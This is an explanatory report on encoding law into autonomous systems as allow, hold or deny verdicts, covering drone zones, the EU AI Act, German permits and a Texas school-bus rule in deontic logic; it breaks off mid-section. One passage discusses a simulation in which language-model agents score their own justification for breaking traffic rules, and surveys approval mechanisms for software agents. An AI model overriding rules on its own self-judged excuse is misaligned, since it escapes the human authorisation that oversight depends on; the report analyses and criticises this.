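# Encoding the law of several jurisdictions in autonomous systems: absolute vetoes and soft blocks that need human authorisation

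## What it means to put law into a machine's decisions

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Robotaxis, delivery drones, trading algorithms and software agents are examples, and all of them do things that the law regulates when people do them. To keep such a system lawful, its builders can write the relevant legal rules in a form that software can execute and have the system check every proposed action against them before it acts. The component that does this checking, called the legal rule layer, returns one of three verdicts for each action: allow, hold or deny.

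### A delivery flight over a chemical works

For example, a customer in the European Union orders a parcel for delivery by drone. The planning software draws the shortest route from the depot to the customer's door, and this route crosses the airspace above a chemical works. Before the motors start, the planner sends the legal rule layer structured data giving the route's positions, heights and times, the class of aircraft, and the operator's registration number. The layer looks up the restricted zones that the route crosses at those times and the rules that apply to them.

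What an autonomous system may do depends on the law of the place. A jurisdiction is an authority with power to make law, usually a state, together with the territory, people or activities its law covers. European Union (EU) law sets the framework for drones, and member states define the geographical zones. Under Article 15 of the EU drone regulation (2025 consolidation), a state may prohibit some or all drone flights in a zone, attach conditions to them, or require authorisation in advance. It must also publish its zones, with their periods of validity, in a common digital format. The aviation standards body EUROCAE maintains specifications for such data, most recently the *Technical Specification for Geographical Zones and U-Space data provision and exchange* (2024).

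If the zone over the works is in force only at night and the parcel goes at noon, the verdict is allow. If the state has prohibited all drone flights there, the verdict is deny. This is a veto, which nobody at the company operating the drone can lift, so the planner has to find another route. If the state requires an authorisation and the layer has no record of one, the verdict is hold. This is a soft block, which lasts until an authoriser, a person entitled to decide, approves or refuses the flight. The authoriser may well be outside the delivery company. *How do I know if can fly in a location?* (2021), a guidance page from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), gives the park authority or the owner of an industrial site as examples. An answer can take up to two days, according to EASA's *Geo-Zones* page, so the parcel may be late.

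A machine's fallback state is what it does while an action is on hold or after a denial. A drone on the ground can stay on its pad, but finding a fallback is harder in the air. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) governs U-space, airspace where drones may fly only with the support of digital services. Service providers there must keep checking the authorisations they have issued against new restrictions, and must change or withdraw them if circumstances require it, even in mid-flight. Operators must have contingency measures ready. A drone that loses its authorisation over a town might hover, turn back or land, and each of these actions has its own legal status.

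A cautious fallback state can still be unlawful. For safety, Google had capped its self-driving cars at 25 miles per hour on roads with a limit of 35, and Californian police stopped one that was doing 24 with a long queue behind it. Henry Prakken describes the episode in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017) and adds that the same driving would break Dutch law, which forbids impeding traffic as well as endangering it.

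The flight also shows the three forms that a legal rule can take. A prohibition forbids an action, such as entering the zone. An obligation requires an action, such as requesting an authorisation before each flight in U-space. A permission allows an action, often as an exception to a prohibition, as when a state lets drones in a given area fly above the usual ceiling of 120 metres. A check on proposed actions can detect a breach of a prohibition directly, but it detects an unmet obligation only if someone has made that obligation a condition of a later action. The U-space regulation already does this, since it allows the operator to start the flight only after the service provider has confirmed that the authorisation is active.

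Only some legal rules belong in such a check. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), which presents a method for turning governance requirements into controls on software agents, sets four tests. The event must be observable before it happens, the rule must be determinate enough to decide, the operation must be able to tolerate the interruption, and a review afterwards must come too late to help. A ban on flying over a chemical works passes all four, but a company's duty to treat customer complaints fairly fails at least the second, so it should be left to people and procedures.

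### A hold differs from a warning

In this report, a soft block stays in place until someone with the authority to decide on the action has done so. Wanting the parcel delivered does not give the dispatcher that authority. In trading systems, "soft block" commonly means a warning that the trader who entered the order can dismiss. Dismissing it is an override, because the person who wanted the action also removes the obstacle to it.

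The same confusion over names exists for drones. Some models carry a geo-awareness system that detects a likely breach of a zone limit and alerts the remote pilot, who then has to act. EASA notes that the system is "also referred to as geo fencing", though it only alerts the pilot. Software agents also use both devices. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys how agents built on language models ask people for approval, and finds at least one mechanism for pausing at run time in 5 academic papers, 15 production systems and 4 plugins. The simplest mechanisms let the user choose between allow and deny. The administrator settings of the coding tool Cursor have four levels: allow, warn, require step-up (a further authorisation) and deny. If an administrator chose "warn" where the law calls for step-up, the log would show many human approvals but none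 from the person whose authorisation the law requires.

Several recent designs for controlling software agents use three verdicts, under different names. In *Faramesh* (2026) they are permit, defer and deny, and an action may run if and only if the verdict is permit. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) calls the middle verdict "approve", which is confusing because it means that approval is still missing. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) calls it "require review". In that design, if no reviewer is available, the empty field counts as pending, never as consent, and an approval covers only the versions of the rule, the input and the output that the reviewer saw. A site owner's consent to the drone's Tuesday route would therefore not cover a route that the planner redrew on Wednesday.

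*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) goes further and divides the hold into two kinds. "Step up" means the action awaits a person's approval, and "defer" means the software cannot reach a confident answer. The two should be kept separate because they call for different authorisers. Where the law reserves a decision, as with the zone over the works, only the person the law names can release the block, but if the software merely lacks a confident answer, the operator can assign someone competent to decide. These four documents are specifications, so their agreement shows what designers think is necessary but is little evidence of how well the result works.

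Authorisation need not involve much human judgement. In U-space, the regulation requires a certified company to accept a flight request if it is complete and correct and the flight would not cross another notified flight in space and time. Software can check these conditions, so the operator gets a second automated check, run by another party. This guards against a self-serving decision but does not provide a person to weigh the circumstances.

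### From advising people to constraining machines

Machines that answer legal questions were proposed before anyone could build them. In 1958 the French jurist Lucien Mehl described two legal machines to a conference in England, one to retrieve documents and one to answer questions. Retrieval systems were built first. The best-known early attempt at answering questions was made by a group at Imperial College London. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how they translated most of the statute into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in the summer of 1983, without expert legal help. The group estimated that the complete Act would take about 500 rules. A demonstration version with about 150 of them ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

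Each rule had the form "A if B₁ and B₂ and … Bₙ", with one conclusion and any number of conditions. Section 1(1) of the Act roughly became "x acquires British citizenship on date y if x was born in the United Kingdom on y, y is on or after the day the Act took effect, and x has a parent who qualifies on y". The program reasoned backwards from the conclusion. To show that Peter was a citizen, it tried to show each condition in turn, using further rules where it had them and otherwise asking the user for facts such as when Peter was born and who his father was. It then confirmed his citizenship, cited the section, and could display the chain of rules behind the answer.

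The user supplied facts already sorted into legal categories and had to judge whatever the statute left vague. The Act uses phrases such as "good character" without defining them, and the simplest way to handle them was to give a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." A lawyer can use an answer like that, but a drone cannot fly a conditional route. Its closest equivalent is the hold verdict, which passes the open condition to someone able to judge it.

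For the next three decades these programs mostly helped officials. Prakken, a researcher in artificial intelligence and law, reviews their record in *On how AI & law can help autonomous systems obey the law* (2016). Public administrations used them on a considerable scale for social benefits and tax, where they reduced mistakes caused by incomplete knowledge of complicated rules, and officials could still depart from the recommendations. From about 2018 governments, New Zealand's among the earliest, took up the idea under the name "rules as code". The public body responsible for a rule publishes or maintains it in executable form, so that software makers do not each have to translate it themselves. Czechia, for example, publishes the boundaries of its drone zones as data files that are themselves legally binding, according to a DroneTrake survey reported by Unmanned Airspace.

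Meanwhile, researchers began to encode law for machines that act. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), Bhuiyan and colleagues encoded Queensland's overtaking rules, ran simulated overtaking scenarios through them, and had domain experts interpret the results. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), by Blycha, Myint and colleagues, proposes tying every registered AI agent to a legally responsible person and evaluating each of its acts against the law in force at that moment. The paper lists empirical validation among its open questions.

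Prakken's two papers explain why the older techniques cannot be applied unchanged to autonomous systems. A program that advises a lawyer usually deals with past events, and a person reads its output before anything happens. An autonomous system has to classify its own next action at run time, often with nobody able to check it. It also has to find the facts itself. For example, Dutch road users must not cut across a funeral procession, which a person recognises at a glance but a car must infer from sensor data. The machine's task is easier in other respects, because it has no opposing party to argue with and most of its cases are routine.

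Two of Prakken's points need adjusting once a system can hold an action until a person authorises it. Prakken expects less need for explanation, since lawful behaviour matters most and a log file can serve if a case comes to court. That is reasonable for a machine that decides alone, but a person asked to authorise a blocked action has to know why it was blocked. AARM accordingly requires a record of the matching policy and the reason for every denial and deferral. Prakken also holds that autonomous systems should be guided by rules rather than governed by them, because some technically illegal behaviour is socially acceptable, such as crossing a forbidden line to pass a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming. A veto allows no such exceptions, so a car with a veto on crossing that line would wait behind the stationary vehicle indefinitely. This is a strong reason to use vetoes sparingly.

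### Exceptions, overlapping laws and change

Law is full of exceptions, and a program can get them badly wrong if it mishandles missing information. Under the British Nationality Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog programs normally treat whatever they cannot prove as false. Sergot and colleagues noticed that a careless encoding would therefore conclude that an infant with no known qualifying parent had none, and refuse citizenship to the infants the section protects. They avoided this by putting the question to the user. The section is also a defeasible rule, which holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it, so the program has to withdraw its conclusion if the parents are later found and do not qualify.

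A drone that treats missing information as false will take an empty search result to mean that no flight restrictions apply. In the DroneTrake survey, fourteen countries, including Belgium, Italy, Norway and Poland, published no zone file. It is prudent for the drone to hold there unless the operator has the zones from another source. Some legal exceptions cannot all be listed in advance. Under a general principle of Dutch law, a driver may cross a red light if doing so is safe and necessary to get a wounded person to hospital, and the same principle covers countless other emergencies. Prakken points out that rule-based software cannot recognise the need for an exception unless someone has programmed it in specific terms.

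Several laws can apply to one action. A connecting factor is a fact that brings the action under a jurisdiction's law, and a single flight may have more than one. Suppose the delivery company registered in one member state and the chemical works is across the border in another. Suppose also that the flight is risky enough to need an operational authorisation, which is a permit for the type of operation. The state of registration issues the permit. The company must then send it to the second state, with any safety measures adapted to local conditions, and wait for confirmation. It also needs the site owner's consent to this particular flight. Union law coordinates these requirements. Dutch traffic law likewise ranks its own sources, so a police officer's instruction overrides a traffic light. There may be no such ranking between two unrelated legal systems, and one can require what the other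 forbids.

Laws change at very different speeds. Prakken found Dutch traffic legislation modest in size and fairly stable, whereas airspace restrictions can appear within a day, which is why U-space providers must label zone information with its time of update and a version number or period of validity. The rules governing the zones also change. Unmanned Airspace's *DFS introduces new rules for flying drones in control zones* reported that the German air traffic control company DFS introduced new procedures for drones around 16 airports on 6 August 2026, with a clearance that applies automatically to flights meeting set conditions. In the United States, the aviation regulator has until 7 December 2026 to issue its final rule on drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the proposed text would in some circumstances require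 crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones.

A change of that kind affects more than one line of code. As their rule base grew, Sergot and colleagues found that even a minor amendment could force a major restructuring, depending largely on how someone had happened to phrase a condition months earlier.

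## Deciding which prohibitions are absolute and which a human may lift

Builders have to label every prohibition as a veto or a soft block before they code it. If they code a soft block as a veto, the system refuses actions that the law allows with permission, so the parcel drone never crosses the chemical works, even after the site owner has agreed. If they code a veto as a soft block, the system asks a person to approve an action that no approval can make lawful, and a person in a hurry may well approve it.

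### Four questions for each rule

A lawyer and an engineer can sort most prohibitions by working through four questions in order. They need to repeat this for each jurisdiction, because states often ban the same thing on different terms.

1. Does the law itself provide for permission, and from whom? If it does, the rule becomes a soft block that only the person or body named in the law can release.
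2. Are the facts, or the meaning of the rule, in doubt? If they are, the system holds the action until a competent person chosen by the operator has settled the doubt.
3. Does the law excuse a breach in some circumstances, for example through necessity? If it does, the builders may add a soft block for those circumstances.
4. Is the harm reversible? The answer fixes what the system does if nobody responds to a hold.

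A prohibition is a veto if the law offers no permission, the facts and the meaning are clear, and no excuse is in prospect.

The statute normally specifies who can give permission, such as an aviation authority, a court, a landowner or the person the action affects. Builders should copy this into the rule, along with the form the permission must take. If the operator already has a valid permission on record, the layer returns "allow" without asking anyone.

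Some doubts are visible when the builders read the law, because the text contains an open-textured term, a word such as "reasonable" whose application needs judgement. Others appear only in operation. For example, a poor satellite signal may leave it unclear whether a drone is inside a prohibited zone, so even a rule coded as a veto can produce a hold. The person who answers that hold determines whether the drone is inside the zone. If it is, the veto applies and that person cannot lift it.

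Necessity is the legal doctrine that lets someone break a rule to avert a greater harm. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code, for example, applies when an act is the only way to avert a present danger, the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms, and the act is an appropriate means. Lawyers distinguish a justification, which makes the act lawful, from an excuse in the narrow sense, which leaves the act unlawful but spares the person punishment. The sorting procedure can treat both as possible excuses. Some prohibitions have no necessity exception. Under the UN Convention against Torture, no exceptional circumstances can justify torture, so a rule derived from that prohibition would be a veto.

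Reversibility comes last because it never makes a prohibited action permissible. An operator cannot fly through a prohibited zone just because the flight leaves no trace. Reversibility matters when the system has put an action on hold for human authorisation and nobody answers. If the action would do lasting harm, as publishing a patient's medical file would, the system has to treat silence as refusal. But if a robotaxi's passenger falls ill and the only place to pull over is a no-stopping zone, the builders can make stopping there the fallback state, because the car can leave a few minutes later, whereas the harm from driving on may be permanent.

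### What an operator's signature can do

A soft block therefore rests on one of three grounds: the law requires someone's permission, there is a doubt, or there may be an excuse. The log entry is "approved" in all three cases, but the legal effect of the approval differs.

Where the law requires permission, the authoriser's decision changes the legal position. An unlawful flight becomes lawful when the authority grants the request, but nobody at the delivery company can make it lawful. If the company's operations manager releases the hold without that permission, the flight is still unlawful, and the company now has a record showing that it knew about the restriction.

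A decision that settles a doubt is a finding about the facts or the law, and it does not change whether the action is lawful. If a compliance officer approves an action after wrongly concluding that a rule does not cover it, the action is still unlawful, although a careful record may help the company show that it took reasonable care.

When necessity might excuse breaking a prohibition, a person has to judge whether the circumstances qualify, and a court may later disagree. Their authorisation does not itself excuse the breach. The person deciding needs to know what the danger is and what else the machine could do, and the operator should settle beforehand who bears the consequences if the court disagrees. German law on driverless cars already gives this type of decision to a technical supervisor.

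The layer should store the reason for each hold and reject a release from the wrong kind of authoriser. An action can need two releases. For example, if the drone's position is uncertain and the nearby zone requires authorisation, the operator's staff first establish where the drone is. If it is inside the zone, the request then goes to the authority.

### Restriction values in drone zone data

European drone data already records much of this distinction in a machine-readable field. EUROCAE's current specification, ED-318, extends the zone data model of an older geofencing standard, ED-269, to matters such as airspace that authorities rearrange at short notice. ENAIRE's *Especificación de intercambio de datos de Zonas Geográficas UAS* (2024), the Spanish air navigation provider's guide to supplying such data, defines the values for a zone's type. PROHIBITED means that no drone may fly in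 the zone while it applies. REQ_AUTHORIZATION means that each flight needs explicit authorisation, CONDITIONAL means that a drone may enter if it meets the stated condition, and NO_RESTRICTION means that anyone may fly without permission. A fifth value, USPACE, marks zones under the U-space regulation.

Another field gives the role of the authority listed with the zone, which may be to authorise flights, receive notifications or only provide information. For a PROHIBITED zone, the role is information, and the zone must use the common definition that applies to every operator and aircraft. The layer can derive a veto directly from this, since the listed authority cannot authorise a flight and no operator has a separate definition. For a REQ_AUTHORIZATION zone, the listed authority can authorise flights. The record may also state the minimum interval between the request and take-off, so the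 planner can tell whether there is still time to request authorisation.

CONDITIONAL is harder to classify. Under the Spanish guide, the authority for such a zone authorises flights only if the conditions field contains AUTHORIZED. *UAS Geographical Zones*, a page from Luxembourg's civil aviation directorate (DAC), describes conditional zones as those that require prior notification, such as the areas around helicopter stations. Nobody has to approve these flights, so the drone may go once the operator has sent the notification and any notice period has run. If an operator that flies in both countries translated CONDITIONAL into a hold everywhere, its staff would have to approve flights that need no approval, and they would probably learn to approve without looking.

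The Spanish guide gives the authority an authorising role even for NO_RESTRICTION zones, which by definition need no permission. Software that based its verdict on that role alone would hold flights that are free to go, so the verdict should come from the zone type. The guide also spells the U-space value in two ways, and software should hold a flight when it does not recognise a value. A yes-or-no field records whether there is an exemption from national or European rules, but the details go into a free-text message intended for the pilot. If the field reads "yes", a person has to read the message to find out what the exemption is.

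### Routine permits and rare exemptions in German law

German administrative lawyers have long distinguished two kinds of ban that allow for permission but give applicants very different prospects. In a preventive ban with a reserved permit, the legislature has no objection to the activity and bans it only so that an authority can check applicants beforehand. Anyone who meets the conditions is entitled to the permit. In a repressive ban with a reserved exemption, the legislature considers the activity harmful in principle, and the authority has discretion to make exceptions in unusual cases.

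Under German trade law, mechanics of agricultural machinery need a permit, while people who lay cables in buildings need only notify the chamber of crafts, according to a list of regulated trades from IHK Frankfurt am Main, the local chamber of commerce. Itinerant traders may not run a pawnbroking business or broker loans to borrowers for a fee. Serviceportal Bremen's *Applying for exemptions from travel trade bans* explains that the authority can grant an exception in an individual case if there is no risk to consumers or the public and no concern about the applicant. The exemption is valid only in the issuing authority's area, so a trader cannot use one from Bremen in Hamburg. The authority can restrict it to certain types of event, limit it in time, and add conditions later.

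Road traffic exemptions work similarly. According to a court decision published by Gesetze Bayern (2021), the Bavarian legal database, a time limit lets the traffic authority check whether the reasons for an exemption still exist. The authority can renew the exemption repeatedly if nothing has changed, and it can reserve the right to revoke it without listing the grounds.

Bans that a routine permit can lift and bans that only a rare exemption can lift both become soft blocks, but the planning software should treat them differently. If a routine permit is needed, it is sensible to apply and wait, since an applicant who meets the conditions will get it. If a rare exemption is needed, the software should treat refusal as the default and plan around the ban unless the operator already has the exemption. The layer needs to store the exemption's area, expiry date and conditions, not just an "exempt"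 flag. It must also be updated when an exemption is revoked, or it will go on allowing actions that are no longer exempt.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, headed *Prohibited AI practices*, contains both absolute vetoes and a soft block. Among other things, it bans social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and building face recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. No official can permit either. The soft block is the ban on live face recognition by police. This distinction goes back to the original proposal. 2021 slides published by the Council of the EU called three of the proposed bans "absolute" and listed police identification separately.

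Even an outright ban applies only if all its conditions are met, which has to be assessed case by case, according to *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover detecting physical states such as fatigue or illness. A call centre may therefore not measure its employees' anger through their webcams, but a haulage company may use a camera that detects when a driver is tired. The exception applies automatically when the facts fit, without a permit from any authority. An autonomous system should therefore hold an action under this rule only when it is unclear whether the ban applies, and the company's lawyer can decide that. The lawyer's answer is provisional, because the European Commission's guidelines on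 Article 5 are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the article means.

The soft block concerns real-time remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, without their involvement, as they pass a camera. Article 5 bans police from using it in public places unless several conditions are met, and a legal rule layer would check them in this order:

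1. The law of the state where the police want to use the system must allow it. The exceptions do not work automatically, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out, because each state has to adopt them in its own legislation. If it has not, the verdict is deny.
2. The purpose must be one that the state has adopted from a closed list: finding missing persons or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; or locating a suspect in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. For any other purpose the verdict is deny.
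3. The police must have assessed the effect on fundamental rights and registered the system in an EU database.
4. A court, or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding, must have authorised this particular use. Until it has, the verdict is hold.

The same request can therefore be held in one member state and denied in another. An authorisation is also limited to a period, an area and particular people, so the layer must check each search against all three limits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, two trained people must separately confirm a match before the police act on it.

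In a justified emergency, Article 5 also lets the police start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. The European Commission's *Recital 35*, a passage from the Act's preamble, confines this to situations where it is "effectively and objectively impossible" to obtain authorisation first. If the court refuses, the police must stop at once and delete all the data and results. The rule layer can therefore allow the search with a deadline. A person at the police force declares the emergency and the system starts a clock. If the court refuses, the system shuts the search down and deletes the results. It should also shut the search down if the 24 hours pass without a request. Article 5 does not specify which officer may declare the emergency, so national rules or the force's own procedures have to. Deletion undoes much of the harm of an unjustified search, but it does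 not help a person whom officers have already stopped in the street.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more bans to Article 5 of the AI Act. They were due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. In the text adopted by the Council of the EU (2026), the consent must be explicit and specific to the image. Only the person depicted can therefore authorise it, and a box ticked by the customer who ordered the image has no legal effect. The other ban covers sexual abuse material involving children. It has an exception where national law provides a defence, such as for medical or scientific purposes, but a commercial image service has no such purpose and should code the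 rule as a veto.

Both bans also apply to companies that supply image systems. Supplying a system is unlawful if it is made to produce such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A supplier whose model could easily produce such images therefore needs a reliable check to sell it lawfully.

### Eight rules sorted

The table applies the procedure to rules from aviation, policing, employment, finance and road traffic. Each verdict is what the layer returns when it has no permission on record.

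| Rule | Verdict | Who can release a hold | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flight over a football stadium, Luxembourg | Deny | Nobody | DAC classes stadiums as prohibited zones |
| Drone flight over a prison, Luxembourg | Hold | The authority responsible for the zone | The law requires permission |
| Building a face database from images collected indiscriminately online, EU | Deny | Nobody | Article 5 offers neither permission nor an exception |
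| Live face recognition by police in a street, EU | Hold if national law allows the use, otherwise deny | A court or independent authority | The law requires permission |
| Inferring the emotions of call-centre staff, EU | Deny, or hold if a medical or safety purpose is plausible | The company's lawyer, on the purpose only | Doubt about whether the exception applies |
| Buying shares when the order may rest on inside information, EU | Hold while this is unclear, deny if it does | A compliance officer, on the status of the information only | Doubt; nobody can license insider dealing |
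| Delivery vehicle entering a closed pedestrian zone, Germany | Hold, but plan as if refused | The road traffic authority | The law provides for exemptions, at the authority's discretion |
| Robotaxi crossing a red light with a wounded passenger, Netherlands | Hold | A person assigned by the operator | Possible excuse, which a court may reject |

Only the stadium and the face database are vetoes in all circumstances. The share purchase needs particular care because whoever wants the trade has an interest in calling the matter doubtful and then resolving the doubt in favour of buying. The compliance officer who decides must therefore be someone else, or the person who wants the trade could lift the hold themselves. The call-centre rule carries a similar risk because a manager can describe almost any monitoring of staff as a safety measure.

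The robotaxi is the most debatable entry. There is a serious objection to making the ban on running red lights an absolute veto, although a builder who thinks mainly of road safety would do so.

### Vetoes and justified rule-breaking

People sometimes break a rule for good reasons, and the law can take those reasons into account afterwards. Diver (2022) argues in *Digisprudence*, a book on how software governs behaviour, that code removes this possibility. Even a strict speed limit can be interpreted when somebody enforces it, for instance if the driver was taking an injured passenger to hospital. Code runs if and only if its conditions are met, and those conditions cover only the circumstances its designer thought of. Diver's example is a library whose electronic books delete themselves at the end of the loan. A librarian might have given more time to a student who fell ill during exams,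 but the software cannot, unless somebody built in a way to appeal.

Diver's argument is about people whom code governs, but it still largely applies to robotaxis because their passengers can have reasons for breaking a rule. In an emergency, a passenger could have driven their own car through a red light and explained why to a judge later, whereas in a robotaxi with a veto they can only wait. The decision is then made by a designer who had to guess the facts in advance, rather than by a court that would have known them.

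A soft block restores some of that room, because a person looks at the actual case before the machine acts and can consider circumstances that nobody foresaw. Diver's remedies for rigid code include delay and oversight, and it provides some of each. But soft blocks are expensive, because someone with a view of the scene and enough training to judge it has to be on duty, and the machine stands still in the meantime. The delay may also make the decision unnecessary, since a traffic light may well turn green before a remote employee has looked through the robotaxi's cameras.

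Another possibility is to let the machine judge whether a breach is excused. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) simulates pedestrians and drivers that decide whether to break traffic rules. Each agent runs on a language model and scores a situation on five things: the risk of getting caught, what others are doing, what others would expect, the benefit of a breach, and its legitimacy. The legitimacy score depends on three tests: complying must cause real harm, the breach must be as small as possible, and there must be no lawful alternative. If the legitimacy score falls below the agent's threshold, the agent obeys the rule, however great the benefit of breaking it.

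The researchers tested the design in a small simulated town, with five runs of each scenario. With GPT-4o, agents broke no traffic rules before a café caught fire. During the fire they broke the relevant rules at 81% of the decision points, while their breaches of unrelated rules stayed at 2%. When a scripted character jaywalked in front of agents who were late for a meeting, 4% followed, compared with 58% of agents with an ordinary design. Removing the legitimacy threshold raised the share to 39%, so the threshold accounts for much of the restraint. Some of the ordinary agents queued at a red light while the building burned, a failure that Diver's argument would predict.

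The experiment supports the three tests as a way to tell an emergency from mere convenience, but it does not justify leaving the decision to the machine. The agent that wants to break the rule also scores its own justification, so it can in effect override the rule itself. Its threshold depends on its personality and is lower for a risk-taking agent, whereas the legal standard of necessity does not vary with temperament. Smaller models did worse. Agents using GPT-4o mini obeyed traffic officers 71% of the time, compared with 94% for those using GPT-4o. All four models in the study date from 2024, and current ones may do better, but that would not remove the conflict of interest. Yehia and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test contested emergencies or conflicting authorities, which is where a legal rule layer would most need help.

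The tests are more useful for setting out what a request to a human authoriser should contain. Before it holds an action because a breach might be excusable, the machine can report which rule it would break, what harm would follow from obeying, and which lawful alternatives it has ruled out. A release should then cover only that rule and last only as long as the danger. In the simulation, agents returned to normal compliance about four time steps after leaving the fire's range, and a release can expire in the same way.

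Some excuses arise too often or too quickly for a person to be asked each time, as in Prakken's example of crossing a forbidden line to pass a stationary vehicle. The operator should get legal advice once and write the exception, with its conditions, into the rule. Where the legislature has already settled on a closed list of exceptions, as it did in Article 5 for live face recognition, builders should not add a hold that a police officer could release for other excuses, because the officer would then be granting an exception that the legislature left out.

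## Writing a legal provision as a machine rule

Once builders decide that a prohibition belongs in the legal rule layer, they have to turn its text into something the layer can execute. Section 545.066 of the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code*, on stopping for school buses, is a useful example to follow through this process. It is short but includes exceptions and a duty that lasts until a specified event, and it was the rule at issue in a robotaxi incident in January 2026.

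The school bus rule applies directly to robotaxis because it governs the "operator" of a vehicle, and section 545.454 of the Code counts an engaged automated driving system as the operator. Any citation goes to the vehicle's owner or to the company that holds the state's authorisation to run it.

### From the text to plain if-then rules

Subsection (a) covers an operator who approaches, from either direction, a school bus that has stopped on the highway "to receive or discharge a student". If the bus is operating its visual signal, the operator must stop before reaching it and "may not proceed until" one of three things happens. Subsection (b) exempts some drivers on divided roads, subsection (f) defines which roads count as divided, and the rest deals with penalties. In plain if-then form, with a name for each rule, this becomes:

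- **STOP.** If the car is approaching a school bus that has stopped on the highway to let a student on or off, and the bus's visual signal is on, then the car must stop before reaching the bus.
- **WAIT.** If STOP applies, then the car must not proceed until the bus moves again, the bus driver signals the car to proceed, or the visual signal goes off.
- **OTHER ROADWAY.** If the highway has separate roadways and the bus is on a different one, then the car need not stop.
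- **LOADING ZONE.** If the highway has separate roadways and controlled access, and the bus is in a loading zone on or beside it where pedestrians may not cross, then the car need not stop.
- **SEPARATE ROADWAYS.** A highway has separate roadways only if a space closed to vehicles, a physical barrier or a dividing section built to impede traffic lies between them. A left-turn lane alone does not count.

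Even this step takes legal judgement. The exceptions in the Code expressly remove only the duty to stop. They would be pointless if the ban on proceeding still applied, so the encoding has to lift both. The condition about separate roadways in LOADING ZONE comes from the opening words of subsection (b), and a programmer who read only paragraph (2) would miss it. A lawyer should confirm each reading, and the builders should record it with the code.

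The rule is an unusual soft block because only the bus driver can release it. It works like a veto for the robotaxi company, whose remote staff can tell the car whether the red lights are flashing but cannot give it permission to pass.

### Duties, permissions and exceptions in logic

Ordinary logic describes what happens, whereas a legal rule describes what ought to happen. Deontic logic adds operators for obligation (O), prohibition (F) and permission (P). It began with the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright and is now widely used for contracts, according to *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020). In its standard form, one operator is enough to define the other two:

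```
F p  =  O ¬p
P p  =  ¬O ¬p
```

"The car must not do p" means "the car has a duty to refrain from p", and "the car may do p" means "the car has no duty to refrain from p". A breach of the duty to stop is then easy to write as `O stop ∧ ¬stop`, which reads "the car has a duty to stop, and it does not stop."

The exceptions need a second device, the defeasible rule, which has the sign ⇒. Another sign, >, shows which of two rules is stronger. Bhuiyan and colleagues' encoding of Queensland's overtaking rules combines the two devices in what logicians call defeasible deontic logic. Their paper is in a workshop volume edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2023), *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*. In the same notation, the Texas rule becomes:

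```
STOP:           approaching ∧ bus_stopped ∧ for_student ∧ signal_on  ⇒  O stop
OTHER ROADWAY:  separate ∧ bus_on_other_roadway  ⇒  P ¬stop
LOADING ZONE:   separate ∧ controlled_access ∧ bus_in_loading_zone
                ∧ no_crossing_on_foot  ⇒  P ¬stop

OTHER ROADWAY > STOP
LOADING ZONE  > STOP
```

Under STOP, a car normally has a duty to stop when it approaches a bus that has stopped for a student and has its signal on. Under OTHER ROADWAY, the car may carry on without stopping if the roadways are separate and the bus is on the other one. Under LOADING ZONE, it may also carry on if the roadways are separate, access is controlled, and the bus is in a loading zone where nobody may cross on foot. The last two lines give each exception priority over STOP.

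Suppose a bus is flashing its lights on the far side of a concrete barrier. STOP and OTHER ROADWAY both apply, and because OTHER ROADWAY is stronger, the car has no duty to stop. If only a left-turn lane divides the road, OTHER ROADWAY does not apply and the car must stop.

Leaving out a priority is dangerous because defeasible logic yields no conclusion when two rules conflict and neither is stronger. A layer that treated "no duty found" as "allow" would then let the car pass the bus, so the layer should treat an unresolved conflict as a hold.

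Some duties arise only after a breach. Logicians call them contrary-to-duty obligations, and van der Torre and Tan define them as obligations that are in force only if another obligation has been violated. They are awkward in standard deontic logic, which has no good way to rank a second-best duty below the one already broken. Governatori and Rotolo (2006) treat them as a special kind of exception and add a connective for duties that repair a breach, usually written ⊗:

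```
O stop_before_bus  ⊗  O stop_as_soon_as_safe
```

Aloud: "The car must stop before the bus, and if it has failed to, it must stop as soon as it safely can."

A robotaxi may well need a second-best duty for when it can't stop before reaching the bus. Suppose the signal comes on when the car is 15 metres away and doing 30 miles per hour. With a reaction time of half a second and firm braking, it needs about 22 metres to stop. If STOP lapsed once the car drew level with the bus, the car would be free to speed up past the children. Section 545.066 provides only penalties for this case, so the builders have to write the second-best duty as company policy, with a lawyer's approval.

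*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* uses a version of deontic logic that also represents what an agent can do. It applies this logic to part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules proposed by Intel, partly to uncover hidden assumptions. In STOP, the hidden assumption is that the car still has room to stop.

### Waiting until something happens

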